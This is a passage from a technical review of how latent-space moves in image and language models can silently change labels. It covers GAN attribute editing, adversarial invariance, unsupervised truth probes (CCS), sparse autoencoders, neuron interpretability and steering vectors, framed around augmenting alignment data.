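Dependence on the seed would be tolerable if a developer could train 50 models and keep the best. Locatello and colleagues checked whether any quantity available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the full training loss, could identify the good models. They found some correlations between these quantities and the disentanglement scores, but no clear pattern.

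They also took the setting that scored best on one labelled dataset, applied it to another, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The transferred setting did at least as well as the random model in 59.6% of trials when the measure stayed the same, and in 52.7% when the measure changed too. Staying with one dataset and one measure gave 81.9%, but this requires labels for that dataset. Even with a good setting, the result depends on the random seed.

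The measures can rank the same models differently. The researchers show two models that look about equally disentangled to the eye. The first scores 0.66 and the second 0.33 on the mutual information gap, but on a measure of whether each coordinate captures only one factor, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.94. Neither measure would settle whether an inherited label is safe, because both average over all the factors. A developer who wants to keep a label for shape needs to know whether the coordinates that will move carry any information about shape, and those coordinates can carry some even in a model with an excellent average.

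Newer image models still have this problem. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) studies diffusion autoencoders, which rebuild a picture by removing noise in steps, and finds that models with similar reconstruction quality can differ in disentanglement. Its training method made the results less dependent on the seed in many settings, but new settings may need tuning, and no robust measure yet exists to guide that tuning without labels. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that different seeds produce markedly different encodings. It gives results for the one seed out of ten with the lowest reconstruction error and lists this best-case choice as a limitation.

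Another response is to train the model without specifying what each coordinate should represent, then find out afterwards what each one does. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) includes a procedure that swaps some coordinates between two examples, decodes the results, and has a pretrained judge identify which factor changed. The same procedure could work for text if the vectors can be decoded and a judge can recognise a change in honesty, since the judge would provide the supervision that the unlabelled data lacks.

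### Directions for age, gender and glasses

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns a vector of random numbers, called a code, into an image. The generator trains against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. This training needs no labels. Researchers look for meaningful directions in the generator's latent space after training, much as a developer looks for a tone direction inside a finished language model.

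Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found directions for five attributes of faces (pose, smile, age, gender and glasses) as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score every face for each attribute with a classifier trained on labelled photographs.
3. For each attribute, take the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and use most of them to fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets of codes.
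4. Use the direction at right angles to that boundary to edit the attribute.

In PGGAN, an early generator of high-resolution faces, the boundaries classified over 95% of the clear-cut faces correctly and over 75% of the rest. Moving along the directions changed the intended attributes, but also others. In a test on 2,000 faces, a move toward greater age raised the age score by 0.50, the score for being male by 0.35 and the score for glasses by only 0.08. But adding glasses made faces look considerably older. A developer who wants to keep a "glasses" label while changing age therefore learns little from testing how glasses affect age.

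These side effects reflect the photographs the GAN was trained on. Older men wear glasses more often in that collection, and the correlations between attributes in the generated faces were close to those in the real ones. Smile and gender were almost uncorrelated in that collection but were correlated in a second one. Entanglement therefore depends partly on the dataset, and two attributes that are separate in one model may be entangled in another.

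Shen and colleagues reduced the leakage by projection. If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, both of length 1, they replaced n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂,

which is at right angles to n₂. In PGGAN the dot product of the two directions was 0.49. After the subtraction, a move no longer changes a code's distance from the gender boundary, and it still moves the code 1 − 0.49² = 0.76 times as far across the age boundary as before. In their example, faces that had become more masculine as they aged now aged with little change in gender.

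The more similar the two directions are, the more the correction reduces the move's effect on age. With a dot product of 0.95, the corrected move would keep only 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 of that effect, and the developer would have to take much longer steps to get a visible change. But when the researchers moved codes far along the gender direction, the faces stopped looking like the same person.

### What projection leaves behind

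Projection makes two directions perpendicular, so it changes little when they are already nearly perpendicular. StyleGAN, a later face generator, converts the random code into a second vector before drawing the face, and almost all the attribute directions in the space of these second vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. Shen and colleagues still found that a move that raised the age score by 0.54 also raised the glasses score by 0.20.

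A move perpendicular to a probe's direction can still change the attribute, because the probe's flat boundary only approximates the real one. The real boundary between faces with and without glasses, for example, may curve through the latent space. A move parallel to the flat boundary can then cross the curved one even though a linear probe detects no change. The condition w·v = 0 therefore protects an attribute only to the extent that the probe's boundary matches the real one.

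Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, show the same failure in pictures, where making a face look older can also add glasses, even after projection. They attribute this to the association between age and glasses in the training photographs and to the use of one fixed direction for every face. Their method, IALS, computes part of the direction from the individual face, using the gradient of a classifier, which gives the change in the code that would alter the classifier's score fastest. It recomputes the direction after each small step.

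To compare methods, they moved each face progressively further and recorded at each step the share of faces in which the target attribute had changed and the share in which a second attribute had stayed the same. If the second attribute were the label, the latter share would be one minus the flip rate. Each method's score was the area under the curve plotting one share against the other, which would be 1 for a perfect method. Fixed directions with projection averaged 0.866 over pairs of attributes, and the best mixture of fixed and face-specific directions averaged 0.903. Classifiers judged whether the attributes had changed, so their mistakes affect these scores.

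The researchers also showed edited faces to 100 people, who marked every result that looked natural, changed the target attribute and preserved the other one. They approved 69.66% of the IALS edits and 62.06% of those made with InterFaceGAN. For GANSpace, which finds directions without labels by looking for those along which the codes vary most, the figure was 35.44%. Labels clearly helped, yet people still rejected about three in ten edits from the best method. (Some of those rejections will have been for an unnatural look or too weak a change, which would not make an inherited label wrong.)

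Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *SC2GAN* that the problem starts in the latent space itself, before any direction is chosen. The space contains few codes for rare combinations, such as old people without glasses or men with lipstick, so a boundary fitted to typical codes for "old" partly separates people by their glasses. Projection removes only linear correlation, and when two attributes are strongly correlated, it also removes much of the intended change.

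Their remedy was to add the missing combinations. They edited faces using only some of the generator's layers, which confined the change to part of the picture, and then searched for codes that reproduced the edited faces. They then refitted the directions on the old and new codes together. They measured leakage by how much the other attributes' scores changed for a given change in the target, with each change expressed relative to that score's normal spread. Leakage fell substantially for every attribute they tested, with two ways of finding directions. Sampling rare combinations from the original GAN worked less well, because there were few of them and the resulting edits made faces unnaturally dark.

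This remedy works only if someone knows which combinations are missing. For faces, a table of attributes shows them. For text, a developer would add answers that are warm and heavily hedged, or cold and overconfident, but would first have to think of hedging as a factor.

### Training on the altered images

Augmentation uses the same latent moves as face editing, but also trains a classifier on the resulting images with their original labels. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) splits StyleGAN's latent vector into a part that may affect the label and a part that should not. Its method, AdvMix, keeps an image's first part and searches for a replacement for the second that makes the current classifier fail, so that the classifier trains on hard cases. It then decodes the combination and gives it the original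 image's label.

They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. AdvMix raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.22% without augmentation to 92.29%, removing about a fifth of its errors. Choosing the replacements at random raised it only to 90.36%. On another attribute, which they did not name, random replacement lowered accuracy from 78.05% to 76.41%, while AdvMix raised it to 79.47%.

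Gowal and colleagues justified keeping the label by assuming that StyleGAN's vectors for coarse detail affect features such as pose, while those for fine detail mainly affect the colour scheme, which should not change whether a face is smiling. This is plausible for smiles but would be wrong for a lipstick detector, since the method also changes make-up. They acknowledge that a suitable split is rarely available, because it is not always known which variations should affect the label.

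A second experiment used coloured handwritten digits, for which the assumption is true by design. Colour can't change which digit it is, so any move that changes only colour is safe. Each digit had its own typical colour in training, but the test digits were coloured randomly. In the hardest version, 99.9% of the digits used to train the generator were red. A simple classifier trained with random replacements got 53.56% right, because it was rarely trained on other colours, whereas AdvMix got 85.00% right.

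In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) used a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a vector of the same size and can convert it back exactly. They left the latent space undivided and shifted the whole vector slightly, either at random or in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. The table gives the classifier's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

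| Training method | 5% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Standard edits, such as flips and rotations | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| Latent moves in a VAE-GAN | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| Mixup (blended images with blended labels) | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| Random latent moves in a flow | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Worst-case latent moves in a flow | 80.4% | 96.6% |

The VAE-GAN, which combines a VAE with a GAN, did worse than standard edits in this comparison. Yüksel and colleagues suspect that inexact decoding is the cause, since encoding and decoding an image may change it even if the vector stays the same. They left separating the benefit of exact decoding from the other advantages of flows to future work. If they are right, text augmentation with VAEs, such as LENS, may have the same problem, because a decoded sentence can differ from the original before any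 noise is added.

The case for keeping the label here rests on exact decoding and small steps. Because the flow is continuous in both directions, a small enough neighbourhood of the vector decodes to a small neighbourhood of the image, but continuity alone does not establish how small is small enough. Measured in pixels, the average worst-case latent move changed the image more than twice as much as the ordinary pixel-level attacks the researchers used for comparison. The altered images closely resembled the training set by a standard statistical measure, but this does not show that they kept their labels, because a convincing picture of a dog would also resemble the training set even if it had started as a cat.

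Searching for the worst case can also make inherited labels less reliable, because the search looks for the altered image on which the classifier does worst according to the old label. If a move within range turns a cat into a dog, a good classifier will answer "dog", its loss under the label "cat" will be high, and the search will tend to select that image. The accuracy gains suggest that this was uncommon on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but they don't measure how often it happened. When Yüksel and colleagues applied the search to test images, their best classifier matched the inherited label 76.4% of the time. The other 23.6% could all be the classifier's mistakes, or could include correct answers to images whose correct label had changed.

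### When the label stays and the picture changes

Research on adversarial examples had already shown how a wrong inherited label could do damage. An ordinary adversarial example is an image with a change that people would ignore but that alters a classifier's answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure, the invariance-based adversarial example, in which the change alters the image's correct label but not the classifier's answer.

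Researchers built an invertible image classifier and divided its final vector into two parts. One part held the scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other held everything else. They combined the class scores from image A with the remainder from image B, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like B, but the network gave it exactly A's scores for all 1,000 classes. The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. The researchers produced the same effect in an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by searching for suitable images.

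The procedure is almost the same as AdvMix: keep the part meant to determine the label, replace the rest, decode, and attach A's label. In Jacobsen's experiment that label would have been wrong nearly every time. Gowal and colleagues used a known property of StyleGAN's layers to choose which part to keep, while Jacobsen and colleagues kept whatever the classifier used. A classifier needs only enough evidence to predict the training labels, and its training loss doesn't penalize ignoring the rest, so the procedure replaces the evidence that the classifier ignores. By the same reasoning, holding an honesty classifier's score fixed would not guarantee that honesty stayed fixed.

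As a correction, Jacobsen and colleagues also proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the leftover part, and training the main network to make that classifier fail. If the leftover part contains no information about the label, replacing it should be much safer. They prove that this helps, assuming the second classifier finds all the label information in the leftover part.

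In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used human judges to measure the damage. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and models that other researchers had trained to give the same answer for every image within some distance of a training image. This training applies the training image's label to all of those images. If one of them shows a different digit, the model learns to get it wrong. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

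One model was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for 87% of the test images under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used an automated method to make 100 altered digits within that limit and had people label them. The model gave 96% of them the original label, but its labels matched people's on only 60% (63% in the paper's more detailed account). One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand, and the model's labels matched people's on 12% of these. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it applied to the original label even when the alteration had made that label wrong.

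More robust models did worse. When people had changed their answer on an automated example at the same pixel limit, a network with no special training gave the new answer 51% of the time, and five robust models did so 8% to 27% of the time. All six models scored 99% on unaltered digits. Ordinary test accuracy did not show this problem because normal test images don't include a 3 with just enough changed pixels to make it a 5.

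Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to the measure of distance. Some changes that preserve a digit's identity are larger in pixels than others that alter it. With a small neighbourhood, the model remains oversensitive to harmless changes outside it, while with a large one, it misses real changes inside it. A better distance would always place two images with the same label closer together than two with different labels. Finding one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled one.

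Augmentation needs less than this, because a developer can take short steps and vary their size from one example to the next. But the safe distance from each example depends on where its label changes, which is the information the developer hoped to avoid collecting.

When the researchers augmented the data with small rotations and shifts, which do not change a digit's identity, the models agreed with people more often. However, models trained to ignore large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

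The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) reports that augmentation helped substantially even at a noise rate of 0.8, as long as the wrong labels were random or came from fixed confusions between classes. With semantic noise, where errors depend on the content of the example, the benefit was small and performance sometimes fell. A leaky move probably creates semantic noise. For instance, a warmth direction that removes hedges would mislabel mainly the answers that needed hedging, and the errors would always favour overconfidence.

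### How image researchers came to treat labels

Some later image methods do not simply copy a label from the parent example. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) blends classes with a diffusion model and then re-annotates each generated image. *Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) generates latent vectors for a requested class and uses that class as the label. This avoids inherited errors, but the label is wrong if the generator fails to produce the requested class. *SGD-Mix* (2025) argues that most image augmentation methods achieve only one or two of three aims: varied images, faithful images and clear labels.

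Pictures are fairly easy to annotate again. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, 40 people labelled digits, and on 98 of the 100 unaltered ones everyone who saw the digit gave the same answer. Such close agreement made it possible to tell when a label had changed and a model had missed the change. People judging honesty would disagree more, because they often can't settle the question from the text alone, and their disagreements could hide a small flip rate.

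Text also lacks a complete list of the factors that can vary. Someone who creates a dataset of cubes knows every factor, so they can detect any side effect. With faces, researchers checked four or five attributes and could notice other changes by looking. With text, a developer can measure side effects only on the attributes that someone thought to label. If the developer trains on the moved vector without decoding it, nobody will notice the text equivalent of glasses appearing when a face is made older.

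The percentages from these experiments are therefore weak evidence about language models. The effect of the seed in a VAE with ten coordinates tells us little about its effect in a network with thousands of dimensions per layer. The counterexamples are more useful, because a single one is enough to disprove a general claim. StyleGAN's directions show that directions at right angles are not always independent, and the digit models show that a model can have high test accuracy and still learn to ignore a change of label. In text, too, a very short edit can change a label, such as removing "probably". If a reward model learns to give the same score to every answer in a neighbourhood that includes such an edit, it will be robust but miss the change of label, like the digit model that mistook a 5 for a 3.

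## What directions found without labels track in language models

A language model may have learned to represent whether a claim is true, since that helps it predict text. If a developer could find that representation, they could leave it unchanged during augmentation, and inherited labels for correctness would be much safer. Developers can train a probe on labelled claims to look for it, but people can supply labels only for questions they can answer. Researchers have therefore tried to find representations of truth and other concepts without labels. The impossibility theorem means that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee success, but the search could still work if language models happen to make the right directions easy to find, which experiments can test.

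### A search for truth by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both and record the activations.
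3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the most obvious difference between the two, which is the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the first and second statements are true.

The training loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability toward zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties other than truth would make both terms small.

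CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward "yes" or "no". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most encouragingly, when prompts to a model called UnifiedQA began with wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This suggests that the activations can contain a right answer even when the output is wrong.

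The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the two ends barely changes the loss. When Burns and colleagues scored the method, they used whichever reading was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose between them that in principle needs no labels.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can fit any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and achieve as low a loss as one that fits truth. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero.

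The second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. Replacing any probe's p with 1 − p for both statements, on any set of questions, doesn't change a corrected version of the loss that treats "yes" and "no" alike, but it can make the probe's answers follow any pattern.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may tend to find the one for truth. To see which probes training finds in practice, the researchers ran CCS on three language models, with 50 random seeds for each method and setting. They compared it with two standard unsupervised methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. The main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

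In the first experiment, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All the unsupervised methods had done well on the original prompts, but on the altered ones their accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the added word, with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

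It is a little surprising that a linear probe could do this. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both statements in a pair the same score and fail the consistency test, so the activations must have contained some combination of the added word and the proposed answer.

Nobody's dataset has random fruit in it, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. (The researchers add that the probes may have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, not her opinion as such.)

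The third experiment was about sorting texts by topic, and Alice gave no opinion on the test item. The examples in the prompt showed that she dislikes capitalism and answers correctly except when a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer on companies too, so this failure was less general than the first two.

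Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to answer literally improved results for Chinchilla, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic for the other two models. If the methods were detecting a model's knowledge, such an instruction should make little difference.

CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA doesn't use logical consistency, so the consistency loss in CCS may contribute little. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that both methods find whatever differs most within each pair.

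Burns argues in defence that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so one could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that training on internet text should lead a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. They also mention that Fry and colleagues improved accuracy by changing the loss. The outputs of the modified probes clustered around 0.5, however, which makes them hard to interpret as probabilities of truth.

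All three language models are old, and a newer one might make truth more prominent. But Alice has a close counterpart in alignment data, because users often state their own view before asking a question. A direction found without labels in such conversations might track agreement with the user. If it did, holding it fixed would keep the altered answers as agreeable to the user as before, but would not ensure that they stayed correct. The researchers' comparison probe, which was trained with labels, worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the right information. A small set of labelled questions, including some where the user is wrong, would expose the problem.

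### How sparsity merges and splits concepts

CCS looks for one concept. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to find them all. It rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, often many times larger than the number of dimensions in h. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ of length 1 and, for any given input, a strength aⱼ. In the classic version, training minimises

½‖h − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |aⱼ|.

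The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so the SAE leaves most features at zero. Another common version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

Neither term in the SAE's loss depends on what a feature means, and the sparsity penalty can favour features that don't match human concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". To see why these might interfere, suppose that the model represents the two concepts by perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for "lion" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each concept reconstructs this activation perfectly with both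 features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE whose "lion" feature points halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, but needs only that feature, at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

The solution with the lower training loss leaves the feature for words starting with L inactive on "lion". Researchers call this feature absorption. In alignment data, a "hedging" feature might similarly work on most text but stay inactive in medical answers, where a "medical advice" feature has absorbed it. A developer who turned down "medical advice" to make an answer less clinical would then remove the hedges too, and the "hedging" feature would not show the change because it would be zero both before and after.

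Sparsity can also split one concept into many features. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the months, which lie roughly on a circle in some models. If an SAE may use only one feature at a time, it needs many directions to come close to every point on the circle. They prove that the number of directions is at least

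C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where d is the concept's dimension, k the number of features allowed at once, t the length of the activation, ε the permitted error and C a constant. For a circle with k = 1, halving the error at least doubles this minimum. With k = 2, two directions are enough.

Even when existing directions can represent a point exactly, adding another can lower the classic sparse autoencoder (SAE) loss. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions has a sparsity penalty of about 1.41λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. Giving the point its own direction reduces the penalty to λ. In one SAE for Mistral-7B, the representation of months was spread mainly over 12 features.

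This splitting may have no natural stopping point. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a larger SAE replaced one feature of a smaller SAE with several more specific ones, and a second SAE, trained on the features of the first, split those features further. So a developer who freezes one "uncertainty" feature in a small SAE might have to find and freeze a dozen in a larger one.

Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, groups the directions (six to a group in their tests on GPT-2) and limits the number of active groups. Using several directions within one group doesn't count further towards the limit, which largely removes the incentive to split. They measured absorption with a test based on the first letters of words. Full absorption, in which every main feature for a letter barely activates and another feature represents the letter instead, occurred 8.7% of the time, against 21.4% for the best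 ordinary SAE. For families of concepts such as weekdays, colours and countries, a broader measure of absorption fell from 46.4% to 23.9%.

These gains came with worse results on two other measures. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for the others. Written descriptions of SASA's groups also predicted their activity slightly less well (83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4%).

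Dalili and Mahdavi also steered Mistral-7B with the groups. Removing the month group's component from the activations cut the probability that the next word was a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that group raised the probability from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. Steering with the group for the other concept, or with random vectors, never raised the probability of a month above 8.3% or of a weekday above 12.0%. So months and weekdays stayed fairly separate, though one might expect them to interfere. Months and first letters are easy cases because a program can recognise every example. To measure how much of honesty a dictionary has absorbed, someone would first have to label many texts for honesty.

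### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then matched each feature in the first SAE with a partner in the second so as to make the partners as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the vectors that detect features or the vectors that write them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

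SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of about 33,000 features. Those trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of 131,000. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unshared features only slowly, and about 35% of the features in one Pythia SAE still appeared in none of the eight others.

Some features without a counterpart in the other SAE were still interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other SAE activated on fragments of longer words. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but a clear description did not guarantee that a feature would appear in both SAEs.

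The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and SAEs trained with the classic loss agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Two dictionaries that differ could both be right if each found a different part of a much longer list of real features. Paulo and Belrose conclude only that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete or universal list of features. If a developer finds no feature for deception in one dictionary, that is therefore weak evidence that a move leaves deception unchanged.

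### The case for reading single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron here is a hidden unit in the MLP part of each layer. It computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the activations passed to later layers. In early work on image models, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

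In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence. From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

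Reactions to the essay were mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, includes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers found that most neurons had one dominant function, though some had several.

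The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. With the same allowed rise in loss, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many in total. Anyone who wants to check every active neuron before trusting a move therefore has more neurons to check in a larger model, even if each one is clear.

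*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAEs directly and found them equally sparse as units for explaining a model's computations. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels, but it adds the name "John" in both, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

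Unlike SAE features, neurons are already part of the model, so a developer can use them without training a second network whose features depend on the random seed. Neurons also partly avoid the rotation problem. The model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons by a rotation would change what the model computes. This is a reason to treat neurons as real units of the computation, but it doesn't show that any one neuron represents honesty.

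### Readable does not mean safe to move

A clear description of a neuron usually covers the contexts in which it is active, but moving the neuron can affect other contexts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts. If a developer adds that vector everywhere, it will also affect text in which the neuron would have been inactive. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by reading steer models about as well as trained methods do. This supports the neuron descriptions, but a vector can change its target well and still disturb something else.

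Many readable neurons may also contribute to one attribute. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, so freezing one neuron labelled "uncertainty" would probably not hold an answer's uncertainty fixed.

Related meanings can also cause problems. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". A neuron that first detected hedges such as "perhaps" might similarly come to detect polite suggestions, such as "perhaps you could see a doctor". Because these uses are related, an auditor could reasonably say that the neuron has one main function. But turning it down to make the advice more direct would also remove hedges from the diagnosis.

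In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the wider assumption that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward their own task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

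Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that a direction made by difference of means would do the same. But they do show that a developer can't assume that a direction found harmless at one strength is harmless at another, or that two safe moves remain safe when combined. Hewitt advises expecting a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and focusing on evaluating the results.

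### Many vectors, one measured effect

Steering vectors usually come from contrasting examples, which are a form of supervision. They have an identification problem all the same. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a vector's effect on behaviour can't reveal which direction represents a trait. For small moves, the model's output scores are approximately

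o ≈ o₀ + α J v,

where o₀ is the output without steering, v the vector, α its strength, and J a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each coordinate of the activation changes. Suppose that some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that J v₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = J v, and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. All such directions together make up the null space of J.

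The argument is correct if a null space exists. As evidence that one does, the researchers recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that they varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But later layers might still respond strongly to a move in a direction in which natural activations rarely vary. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that later layers ignore.

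The main experiment covered five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in a Llama and a Qwen model. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a steering vector v by difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and a classifier scored the outputs for the trait. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

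They also used PCA to build a second vector for each trait. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet the sentiment scores they produced differed by only 0.19.

All these effect sizes compare one steered output with another, so any two vectors would look equivalent if steering barely changed the trait. The paper plots trait scores from strength zero upward and states that steering reliably shifts behaviour as intended, but the effect sizes don't measure that shift. The opposed pair is a reason to measure it. If the two vectors are equally long, the second equals −0.54 times the first plus 0.84 times a perpendicular vector of the same length. If effects also add up as in the formula, both vectors could raise sentiment equally only if the perpendicular vector had about 1.8 times (1.54/0.84) the effect of the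 first, which is far from having no effect. It may be more likely that neither vector changed sentiment much.

A further test measured how much adding the perpendicular vector, scaled to the same length as v, changed the raw scores that the models assign to possible next words. A vector in the null space would not have changed these scores. The perpendicular vector changed them 85% to 105% as much as steering with v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

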